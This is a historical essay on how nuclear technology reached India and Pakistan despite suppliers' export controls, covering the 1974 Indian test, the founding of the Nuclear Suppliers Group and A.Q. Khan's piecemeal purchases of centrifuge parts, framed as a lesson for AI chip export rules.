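# How nuclear technology leaked through suppliers outside the controls, and what that teaches about AI

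## What is supplier-side leakage, and what did nuclear export rules cover before 1974?

Nuclear export controls are government rules on who may buy nuclear material, the equipment that makes or uses it, and the knowledge behind that equipment. Governments began to discuss them in the 1950s, when civilian trade in reactors and uranium began, because a country can use much of what it buys for a power programme to build a bomb. Each government licenses only its own companies' exports, so the rules reach only suppliers whose governments accept and enforce them. The United States faced the same problem when it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022.

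Supplier-side leakage occurs when controlled technology reaches an excluded buyer because a supplier, broker or transit country is outside the controls or does not enforce them. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), judges that diverted foreign supplies played a prominent role in the known cases of proliferation, and classes all of these cases as export control failures. The term "failure" here covers both sellers who broke a rule and sellers who were not bound by one, as in much of the early nuclear trade.

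Leakage takes four forms, and each needs a different remedy. A supplier state may stay outside the rules and sell what its competitors withhold; the others can then try to bring it in, or relax their own terms to match. A firm inside a member state may sell goods that appear on no control list, such as special steels or vacuum pumps with ordinary industrial uses. These sales are legal until the government adds the goods to the list or starts regulating exports by their intended use. A broker may order listed goods to a country with weak export law and send them on under new papers. And a person may carry designs out of a laboratory, which customs checks for physical goods can miss. Real cases tend to combine these forms, since an engineer with stolen drawings still has to buy metal and motors and have them shipped.

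### The two routes to weapons material

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium for its core. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that the plants that produce these materials therefore need special scrutiny. Knowledge of how to build a bomb, by contrast, did not stay secret for long.

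Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a uranium-fuelled reactor when uranium-238, the most common form of the metal, absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with unused uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, operators cut up the fuel by remote control, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Without a reprocessing plant, a country cannot use the plutonium its reactor makes.

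The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the lighter form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors burn fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers generally want about 90. Enrichment, which raises this share, is difficult because uranium-235 is almost chemically identical to the heavier form and only slightly different in weight.

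A gas centrifuge uses that difference in weight. Operators feed a uranium gas into a thin upright cylinder that spins at tens of thousands of turns a minute. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, a plant pipes the richer gas from one to the next in a chain of thousands, called a cascade. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, the US government tried to stop Brazil from buying a West German centrifuge as early as 1954, and in the 1960s it tried to keep improved designs secret.

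Diplomats call enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive" because the same plant can supply a power programme or a weapons programme. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons-grade uranium if its operators rearrange the piping or feed the product through again. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. A weapons laboratory could also use the plutonium that a reprocessing plant recovers for fuel.

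### Safeguards on one item and on a whole country

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Operators keep records of their material, and inspectors visit to check the records against what is there. Safeguards can warn of diversion but do not physically prevent it. Western officials who sketched such a system in 1959 proposed one inspection a year for the smallest reactors and six for larger ones, with no resident inspectors. In their conclusions, in the National Security Archive's *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), they admitted that they were not aiming for a foolproof system and wanted "to buy time" until East and West could agree on something stronger.

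The IAEA's first safeguards were item-specific, meaning that inspectors followed the reactor, equipment or batch of fuel named in an agreement. According to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the agency's board approved rules for small reactors in 1961, extended them to large reactors in 1964, and by 1968 had a redesigned document that also covered reprocessing and fuel plants. In 1970 the board approved a model agreement for full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities.

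The difference matters most when a country has one reactor under inspection and another outside it. Suppose it buys reactor A abroad and accepts inspection of it as a condition of sale, then builds reactor B at home with its own uranium. Inspectors count every fuel rod at A and correctly report that none are missing, but nobody inspects B. The country can extract plutonium from B's spent fuel without breaking its agreement, and B's engineers may well have learned their trade at A. Full-scope safeguards would cover both reactors, but they depend on the country declaring what it has, so a hidden third plant would escape inspection until somebody found it.

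### The rules as they stood in early 1974

The United States kept atomic technology classified until December 1953, when President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. It then deliberately relaxed its secrecy and declassified a good deal, and the nuclear trade began, as Stewart (2025) recounts from British archives in *Finally a functional regime*. In one early transfer, Canada supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two governments had settled the deal before the IAEA existed. Eisenhower had meant the agency mainly to reverse the arms race by reducing American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. Fischer notes in *Looking back* that when the agency got under way in 1957, none of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it looked likely to happen soon.

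Nuclear trade grew. Alec Baer, the opening speaker at a conference recorded in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls* (1999), recalled that suppliers rushed into the new market at a time when no country would accept any restriction on its nuclear programme. A supplier that insisted on inspections therefore risked losing the sale to one that did not.

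Exporters understood this by 1959, when officials from Australia, Canada, South Africa, Britain and the United States met in London. They concluded that safeguards would work only if all suppliers, at least in the West, applied a common standard, and that they should approach France next. Each of the five reserved the right to reconsider safeguards on its own exports if suppliers did not act together. In a message to Washington that the National Security Archive has also published, British officials said Britain could not promise to keep its safeguards policy unless every leading supplier, including the Soviet Union, refrained from sizeable unsafeguarded sales.

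The London group also drafted an early list of goods that should trigger safeguards. It included uranium, plutonium, reactors and enrichment equipment. Exporting a reprocessing plant would have led to inspections only if the plant handled material already under safeguards. The Canadian delegate pointed out that an industrially advanced country with its own uranium could buy only a reactor design, build the reactor itself and avoid safeguards entirely. The British and American delegates replied that controlling the export of information was impracticable.

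In the 1960s Western exporters met again as the Western Suppliers Group, which the United States convened after India began looking for a power reactor. According to Stewart, these meetings produced a shared understanding of the problem but no coordinated controls. France insisted on deciding sales case by case.

The first general obligation came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Most of its members renounce nuclear weapons and, under Article III.1, accept full-scope safeguards. Article III.2 covers exports. It bars members from providing any non-nuclear-weapon state, for peaceful purposes, with nuclear material or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce bomb-usable material, unless the nuclear material comes under safeguards (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation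 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

That left exporters to work out which equipment was "especially designed or prepared", because the treaty does not define the phrase. Fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to settle the matter, led by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and became known as the Zangger Committee. According to its own history, the committee is informal and its decisions do not legally bind members; each government applies them through its own export law (Zangger Committee, 2026). The members also wanted terms that kept commercial competition fair. The Soviet Union stayed away at first and dealt with the committee through the Americans. *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), Nonproarchive's summary of a 1973 British file, describes Soviet diplomats giving the US mission their own list of items while declining to attend the next meeting.

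The committee reached agreement in 1972. Its members did not announce the result to the IAEA until 22 August 1974, three months after India's nuclear test, so in early 1974 the rules amounted to an unpublished understanding among exporters. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) contains the text. Its equipment section became known as the trigger list, because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards. It covers:

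- reactors and their main parts, such as pressure vessels and control rods
- heavy water and very pure graphite, which some reactors need in order to run on natural uranium
- plants for reprocessing spent fuel and for making new fuel
- equipment for separating the isotopes of uranium, which means enrichment

A buyer outside the NPT had to promise that material from the supplied facility would not go into nuclear explosives, and had to accept IAEA safeguards on that material. Exporters also had to obtain assurances against re-export to another country outside the treaty without the same safeguards.

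### What the rules left out

Buyers outside the NPT got lighter terms than its members. Every member without nuclear weapons had to accept full-scope safeguards, which opened all of its nuclear activities to inspection. For non-members, the memoranda required safeguards only on material connected with the exported item, so a buyer could keep a second, uninspected reactor. Fritz Schmidt, the committee's chairman in 1999, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group seminar that limiting safeguards in this way was a misreading of the treaty. Article III.2 refers to "the safeguards required by this Article", and he argued that the only safeguards the article requires are full-scope ones and that any other reading rewards states for staying out. His reading of the text is persuasive, but exporters in 1974 followed the looser one.

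The list was also short and lacked detail, partly by design. Britain worked to keep it as short as possible and favoured items that officials could readily identify, according to the archive summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). Enrichment equipment had a single line, which an annex explained as "each of the major items" designed for the purpose. The committee added detail on centrifuges only in 1984. For reprocessing, the annex named two pieces of equipment besides the plant itself: machines for chopping spent fuel, and specially shaped tanks for dissolving it. Schmidt recalled that parts of the list referred only to complete facilities because members thought this was enough to hinder secret programmes. They were picturing a customer who would buy a whole plant, so one who bought it in pieces from firms that also sold to ordinary factories would have met few of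 these controls.

The export rules did not cover know-how. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) notes that Article III covered equipment but did not specify technology as such, and that the Zangger Committee followed suit. An exporter had to insist on safeguards when shipping a reprocessing plant, but not when selling the blueprints and training the staff. The Canadians had described this loophole fifteen years before. Article IV of the treaty even commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. Article I does forbid helping others build a bomb "in any way", but it binds only nuclear-weapon states, and West Germany and the Netherlands, which both had centrifuge expertise, were not among them.

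France was a major exporter, but it had refused to sign the NPT and did not belong to the committee. American dominance of the nuclear market was ending, and Howlett's *EURATOM Nuclear Safeguards and the International Debate over Nuclear Export Controls* names France, West Germany and Japan as the main challengers by the 1970s. France could lawfully sell listed equipment without safeguards, and that possibility weakened other suppliers' commitment to the list. In a report of 25 March 1974, published by the National Security Archive, a committee of senior US officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they feared that "France will undercut them". The US official Charles Van Doren, whom Stewart quotes, later thought that tying the list to the treaty had made matters worse, because a government that rejected the NPT could hardly accept rules written to interpret it.

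The March report recommended persuading France to follow the committee's list and opening talks on new restraints with the other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India tested its device eight weeks later.

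## How did India's 1974 test lead to the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied as foreign aid. The test led the United States to bring the main nuclear exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Eighteen months later the exporters had a common set of rules, but the rules did not require a buyer to open its whole nuclear programme to inspection, which was the condition several exporters wanted most.

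### The reactor and the plutonium

Canada agreed to provide the reactor in April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme. According to Nonproarchive's summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design, manufacture and supervision of the work and train the staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million, and started up in July 1960, according to the campaign group CCNR (1996).

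CIRUS stood for Canada, India, Reactor and United States. The Americans supplied the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Heavy-water reactors are efficient at making plutonium. Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load of fuel (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). India made a separate promise of peaceful use in its 1956 heavy-water agreement with the United States.

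Neither supplier had many ways to check on India. A Canadian official explained, in a conversation published by the National Security Archive, that Canada could not add safeguards to a supplementary agreement because the original had none. Canadian inspectors did sometimes visit, and Firstpost reports that data they saw in June 1968 worried them because it suggested that India was working towards a nuclear device. By 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

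India also had its own reprocessing plant beside CIRUS at Trombay, near Bombay, so it could extract plutonium without asking a supplier. An American satellite photographed the reactor and the plant in February 1966, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India took spent fuel rods from CIRUS, separated the plutonium and used it in the test.

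### Was it a "peaceful" explosion?

The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Its legal case was stronger than it may sound, because India had not signed the NPT and its promises to Canada and the United States covered "peaceful purposes" without mentioning explosives. Since the 1960s, Indian negotiators had insisted on the freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had said in May 1973 that India was studying the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives. On the day of the test, the American embassy in New Delhi reviewed such statements for signs of deceit. Schneider cabled his ambassador, "We find no dissimulation here" (*Indian Nuclear Explosion*, 1974).

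The suppliers replied that a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. In October 1970 the State Department had told India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, and that the United States would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium, for any purpose, as a peaceful use. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau of Canada gave a similar warning after India stopped providing figures on plutonium production. India therefore knew how both suppliers interpreted its promises but had never accepted their interpretation. As the Carnegie Endowment notes, India now admits that it was testing a weapon design, contrary to its original claim about the test's purpose.

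Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but India could turn to another supplier that did not punish it. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage the test beforehand but did not criticise India afterwards, and it stepped in as a supplier when Canada stopped sending reactor fuel and equipment. Moscow was careful to sell only technology under safeguards, according to Hungarian diplomatic files that the National Security Archive describes.

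### Kissinger chooses a small meeting

The test surprised American officials, partly because the Nixon White House had given nuclear proliferation a low priority. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had shown little interest in the NPT. On 3 June 1974 he signed a directive ordering consultations with other suppliers on common principles for selling enrichment technology. Two weeks later he admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards on the heavy water had also been "lousy". Sharp asked what they should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear power, and Kissinger evidently had no answer.

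At a staff meeting in early August, he decided to go ahead with a suppliers' conference. The meeting's record, published by the National Security Archive, shows him arguing that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States. He was reluctant to have his country "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a problem that others had more reason to fear. He wanted them to share the work, and he wanted to approach Moscow and Paris first.

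Later that month, *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* gave Kissinger two options for whom to invite. Fred Iklé, the agency's director, wrote it with Winston Lord, who headed policy planning at the State Department. One option was a discreet meeting of the seven most significant suppliers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The other was a publicised conference that would add countries such as Sweden, South Africa, Australia and India.

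Most of the State Department's bureaus preferred the small meeting, mainly because seven governments would find it easier to agree and France was more likely to come. A larger conference could hardly leave India out, and Iklé and Lord expected India to play "a spoiling role" if it attended. They also saw that a small group would look more like a suppliers' cartel and would exclude the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia, which were among the strongest supporters of non-proliferation. They suggested describing the seven as a nucleus that might grow. Kissinger approved the small meeting on 7 September.

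### Why everyone waited for France

The American invitation contained five proposals. By late December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, which meant France. Japan had not replied. West Germany and Japan's caution made commercial sense, because France might undercut them.

American officials thought France could be persuaded. It did not want its standing as a nuclear power eroded, it was investing in enrichment plants that new competitors would undercut, and it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing also took proliferation more seriously than his predecessors had. But French diplomats feared that developing countries would accuse them of joining a cartel. They also feared that the other suppliers would outnumber them and either press them into unacceptable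 policies or make them look like a "renegade".

President Gerald Ford raised the matter with Giscard in Martinique in December, and months of secret talks followed. French officials said the result would be "the least common denominator", and George Vest, who led the American side, conceded that such efforts tended to end that way. The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, then asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect existing contracts, and that its meetings would stay confidential. Kissinger gave all three assurances in April 1975, and the seven governments met in London later that month.

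According to *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, by two National Security Council staff members, the suppliers generally agreed from the start that a buyer should promise not to make explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought, guard it properly and pass it on only under the same terms. They disagreed over enrichment and reprocessing plants. France would not require a buyer of these plants to accept safeguards on its entire fuel cycle, and West Germany generally sided with France. The other suppliers, whatever their own views, would not accept conditions stricter than those France accepted.

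### What the suppliers proposed and what they agreed

The suppliers agreed on the text in November 1975, and the IAEA published it in February 1978 as circular INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The table compares that text with the American proposals of 1974. Stewart lists those proposals, and Nonproarchive's *Page 46 from FCO 66751* (2023) summarises a British copy of them.

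| Subject | American proposal, 1974 | Guidelines agreed in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Supply only under agreements on peaceful use | Buyer's government must formally rule out "any nuclear explosive device" |
| Safeguards on the goods supplied | IAEA safeguards, including on nuclear material the goods produce | The same, with exceptions only after consulting the other suppliers |
| Safeguards on the whole country | One possible condition for selling enrichment or reprocessing technology, or weapons-grade material | No requirement; suppliers will reconsider their safeguards rules jointly "whenever appropriate" |
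| Enrichment and reprocessing | "Special restraint", perhaps with multinational ownership | "Restraint"; suppliers should encourage multinational plants; enriching above 20 per cent needs the supplier's consent |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | Required | Required, at levels that depend on the type and amount of material |
| Regions at risk of conflict | Stringent conditions possible | Suppliers consult other governments "as each deems appropriate" |
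| Resale to a third country | Not among the five points | New buyer must give the same assurances; the most sensitive items also need the supplier's consent |
| Changing the rules | Not among the five points | Unanimous consent |

The ban on "any" explosive device addressed India's argument, because a buyer could no longer accept a peaceful-use clause and then decide for itself what the clause allowed. The guidelines also covered know-how, which the Zangger Committee had left out. A country that bought an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant had to put copies of it under safeguards as well. For at least twenty years, suppliers would treat any new plant of the same type as a copy, so the buyer could not avoid inspection by claiming to have designed it independently.

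This rule had two limits. It did not apply to reactors, so a country could still copy an imported one and keep inspectors out of the copy. India was already building two large unsafeguarded reactors, and American analysts estimated on the day of the test that these could eventually yield enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons. The guidelines also defined technology as "technical data in physical form", which covered drawings and manuals but not what an engineer remembered.

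In the summer of 1975 the Americans had asked for stricter rules than the suppliers finally adopted. The State Department's *Discussion Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group* would have required any exported enrichment or reprocessing plant to be multinational, with the supplier taking part in its policy decisions and technical operations. A supplier could have made an exception only after consulting the others. This requirement met strong opposition, and under the final text suppliers are only to "encourage" such arrangements. The paper would also have barred sales of reactors or nuclear material unless the supplier and buyer had agreed on where the buyer could reprocess the fuel and store the plutonium. In the final version, suppliers "should endeavour" to include such terms where practicable.

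The guidelines were not legally binding, and some governments could not yet apply them in full. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each wrote to the IAEA in January 1978 to say they lacked the laws to implement the rules on technology transfer. The suppliers had also left dual-use items off the list, although they knew these could be a problem.

### The loss of full-scope safeguards

Canada fought hardest to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Britain and the United States wanted the same, although the American paper of 1974 had mentioned such safeguards only for the most sensitive exports. According to Stewart, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour before the September 1975 meeting and expected two more to follow if France, the only outright opponent, agreed.

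France objected on principle because it considered the NPT discriminatory. French officials said that requiring a non-member to open all its facilities to inspection was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on a state that had never accepted them. They were willing to align suppliers' rules so that none won sales by offering weaker safeguards, but they would not go further.

British officials looked for a way round this in August 1975. They proposed a principle they called contamination, which would put any plant that handled safeguarded material under safeguards itself. If a country moved fuel from an imported reactor to a reprocessing plant it had built at home, inspectors would follow the fuel into that plant. They hoped France would find this almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards and accept a compromise, in which only the sale of sensitive technology would trigger inspection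 of the whole country. The French instead offered a milder version, which followed the material produced in exported facilities, and called it "the practical equivalent" of what Canada wanted. It was weaker, because a country could avoid inspection of its home-built plants by keeping them separate from its imports.

In a second memorandum, written just before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that most of the other suppliers would back at least some stricter terms and that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany. They advised against a confrontation because American nuclear exports gave Washington little leverage over either country, Kissinger had promised not to isolate France, and the talks could collapse. They admitted that the likely agreement was "less than we would desire" but called it a significant accomplishment, because a year earlier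 nobody in Washington had known whether France would apply any safeguards at all.

The French worried about publicity as well as substance. In October the Financial Times published an account of the secret talks, and British and American officials feared that the leak would cost them French cooperation. According to Nonproarchive's summary of their discussion, *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), they thought Canada would probably go along if France accepted the proposed wording on safeguards and stated its own position separately. Canada did give way, though at lunch with Kissinger that month Trudeau still seemed interested in full-scope safeguards and complained of "crass business interests" that considered the problem insoluble and wanted to carry on selling.

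The bargain gave France a veto over later changes, because they needed unanimous consent. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter's administration pressed the group to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Most members agreed, but France and West Germany refused, and France talked of leaving. The Soviet Union told the IAEA in January 1978 that it would keep working for the condition, and Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would apply it to their own exports. After a gap in full meetings that lasted until 1991, the group adopted the condition in 1992 and exempted India from it in 2008.

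Elliott and Lodal were probably right about the choice they faced in 1975. Without France, West Germany would not have joined and Japan probably would not have either, leaving the remaining exporters to follow stricter terms while three competitors sold on easier ones. With France in the group, all seven accepted a minimum standard. The mistake, if there was one, was to promise that later changes would require consensus, as the first agreement had.

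### The sales to Brazil and Pakistan

The "restraint" that the guidelines asked for did not require suppliers to cancel two sales already under way. West Germany was selling Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France had agreed to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. American officials thought the Brazilian deal had weak safeguards, and news of it made them more eager to bring France into the talks, since West Germany would not join without France. But Kissinger had promised that the group's decisions would not be retroactive, which exempted existing contracts. Elliott and Lodal warned him that the guidelines would permit both deals, along with a planned French sale to South Korea, and that people who had read about the talks expected the group to stop such exports.

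Any pressure on a government therefore had to come from another government. France had tightened the safeguards on the Pakistani plant, and it cited this as evidence of good faith when it rejected full-scope safeguards. The United States kept pressing France to cancel the sale, and France agreed, informing Pakistan in March 1977, according to Stewart. The guidelines would have allowed the sale; the French decision came from American diplomacy and a change of mind in Paris. West Germany resisted a proposed moratorium on sensitive exports in 1976, partly because of its contract with Brazil.

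### Was it a cartel?

Critics in developing countries saw the group as a cartel of countries that already had nuclear technology. Seven industrial states, four of them with nuclear weapons, had met in secret to decide what everyone else could buy. The NPT had promised its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, yet these suppliers were agreeing to withhold the most valuable parts, even from members. The guidelines covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons. British officials' aims for the 1975 talks included protecting Britain's status as a nuclear weapon state and sparing its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens.

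In letters accompanying the published text, the founders wrote that they recognised the need for nuclear power and wanted to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition", so that no exporter could win an order by requiring weaker safeguards. They invited other governments to adopt the same principles. France sought confirmation that the rules would apply to both NPT members and non-members. The group admitted Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1976. With the addition of Switzerland, fifteen governments endorsed the guidelines in 1978.

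The State Department had been reluctant to publish the guidelines, partly because they would show that full-scope safeguards were missing. According to the National Security Archive, the wish to dispel talk of a "secret cartel" outweighed that concern.

A commercial cartel restricts supply to raise prices. The comparison is weak on that point because the guidelines set no prices or quotas, and the members kept competing for reactor orders. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, because customer countries had no part in writing the rules they would have to follow. The members discussed admitting some of these countries, which might have included India and Pakistan, but decided nothing.

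### Did the test strengthen the NPT?

The test also affected governments that had signed the NPT but not yet ratified it. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, argues that the test made them less likely to ratify at first, but more likely later. In Italy the explosion set off a public argument in which some writers called for an Italian bomb. In June 1974 Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said his government was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify. Opponents of ratification in both countries could cite the test as proof that the treaty was failing.

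American policy had made it somewhat easier for countries to delay ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to press them to ratify, and in 1972 he privately told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might "take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". After the Indian test, Kissinger reversed this advice, and American and Canadian officials began to use nuclear supplies as leverage.

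Canada was more direct than the United States. In March 1975 it told Italy that it would seriously consider a uranium supply agreement only after Italy ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials hinted that loans for Italian power stations might also depend on ratification. Italy ratified on 2 May, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, said Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on it. American officials repeatedly assured Japan that they now wanted it to ratify, and Japanese industry took the suppliers' meetings in London as a sign that countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying fuel. Japan ratified in June 1976.

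O'Mahoney's dates point to Canadian pressure as the reason South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. The Canadian foreign minister wrote on 6 January that Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified, and by 26 February the Canadian embassy had learned that President Park Chung Hee had decided to do so. Many scholars credit the US Congress instead, because a Senate resolution sought to hold up a loan for a Korean reactor, but that resolution was dated 7 March, after Park had decided.

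The argument is most convincing for Italy, where the prime minister gave the reason himself, and for South Korea, where the order of events fits. Japan also had other motives, including its own safeguards negotiations with the IAEA. O'Mahoney does not attribute every ratification of the period to the test, because the West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before it.

Each of the three countries accepted full-scope safeguards when it joined the treaty. Canada and the United States had thus persuaded individual customers to accept the condition that France blocked in London, but only customers that needed what they sold. South Korea continued its secret weapons programme after ratification, then cancelled it in December 1976 because of American threats and poor technical progress.

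## How did Pakistan buy an enrichment plant despite the suppliers' rules?

Pakistan bought its enrichment plant piece by piece, and most of the pieces were on no supplier's control list. The 1975 guidelines covered enrichment equipment only if it had been designed for that purpose, so they did not cover valves, steel tubes and electrical gear with ordinary factory uses. Pakistan needed to know which of these goods to order and who made them, and it learned much of this from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands.

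### What Khan took from the Netherlands

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory. It did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Within a week he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, without official clearance but with his employers' consent, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

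Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) describes a series of Dutch mistakes, based on the British government's file on the affair. A joint commission of the three governments had to approve any outsider who worked on the project. A security officer failed to tell the commission about Khan, and the Dutch later forced the officer to retire. In late 1974 Khan spent 16 days translating German centrifuge documents. His employers let him take papers home, where his wife helped with the translation. People at the plant saw him in the production area with a writing pad, and he asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings.

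Accounts differ on when Khan began collecting information for Pakistan. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence started watching him soon after he arrived because he asked about technical matters outside his job. The British file contains no grounds for suspicion before 1975 and no sign that he came as a spy. But in September 1974, four months after India's test, Khan wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to offer his services. He did the translation work after sending that letter, so whatever his intentions in 1972, he had already volunteered to help Pakistan when he read the German designs.

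FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Laufer also reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him.

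The suppliers' guidelines covered centrifuge drawings, but they worked through export licences, and Khan did not apply for one. The drawings' main protection was the secrecy that the United States had been arranging with the Dutch, British and West Germans since 1960 (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*). According to *Part 1*, that approach was flawed because officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see the designs, although the vetting for a clearance was not meant to prevent proliferation.

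### Why the names of suppliers mattered

Laufer considers the companies more important than the technology. A drawing shows the shape of a part but not which workshop can make it accurately enough, and Pakistan had little industry capable of such work. Urenco's suppliers had already learned to do it. A firm that had filled a Dutch order could fill a similar one from Pakistan, and if the goods were unlisted, it had no legal reason to refuse.

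Pakistan began buying equipment before Khan left. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for inverters, electrical devices that control the speed of motors. Pakistan later bought many components from Dutch companies that Khan knew. It also bought 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them. He wrote from Pakistan to Urenco's staff and contractors, sometimes through others, to ask for more information.

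The buyers ordered parts and materials instead of centrifuges, because a complete machine would have been on the trigger list. They also spread their search across countries, looking for inverters in Britain, valves in Switzerland and bellows (flexible metal parts) in France. Officials in any one country therefore tended to see a single unremarkable sale. British officials called the buying "piecemeal" when they worked out part of it in 1978, according to the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978).

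Intermediaries placed many of the orders and said, often plausibly, that the goods were for ordinary industrial use. India's foreign minister told his parliament in November 1978 that factories used the same kind of inverter to make synthetic fibres (Rajya Sabha, 1978). Where an export control list sets a technical limit, buyers can also order goods just below it. Pakistan did not need to do this for British inverters, because Britain had set no limit for them in 1976.

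### The Swindon inverters

The best-documented purchase began in late 1976 at Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, a small company in Swindon, England. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, reconstructs it from British files. TEAM Industries, a West German consulting firm, wanted inverters for the Pakistani government's ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. TEAM did not say what the inverters were for, but Emerson's managing director, E.S. Harris, suspected a centrifuge plant and told British Nuclear Fuels, the state nuclear company. He added that the order was worth £400,000 and would save jobs.

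British Nuclear Fuels, which had bought similar equipment from Emerson, agreed that these inverters could only be for centrifuges. Michael James, who handled the case at the Department of Energy, thought the purpose was probably military. Denis Fakley at the Ministry of Defence thought it might all be "wholly innocent". James was surprised to have heard nothing earlier from the intelligence services. He also feared that officials would look silly if they blocked the sale and the inverters turned out to be for a paper mill.

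The argument had limited practical importance because exporters needed a licence only for goods named in the Export of Goods (Control) Order 1970, and inverters were not among them. The Department of Trade expected to revise the order in two or three months to cover such products. British diplomats asked West Germany whether it could stop the sale at its end, but this had no result, and Emerson shipped the first inverters in 1977.

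In March 1978 Emerson received a second, much larger enquiry, this time from Weargate, a supply agent acting for Pakistan. Craig values the enquiry at £2 million, while a press report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) gives £1.25 million for the contract that followed. The inverters were supposedly for a textile mill. Christopher Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the factory and pointed out that it could not spin cloth.

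Britain now consulted Washington. In a note of 28 March, attached to Locke's *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (1978), British officials admitted that in 1976 they had found no legal way to stop the first sale. They asked whether the Americans thought the trigger list covered inverters. Allen Locke of the State Department replied that inverters might fall within the spirit of the list, if not its letter, and that he had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges. By Laufer's dating, Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time a week later.

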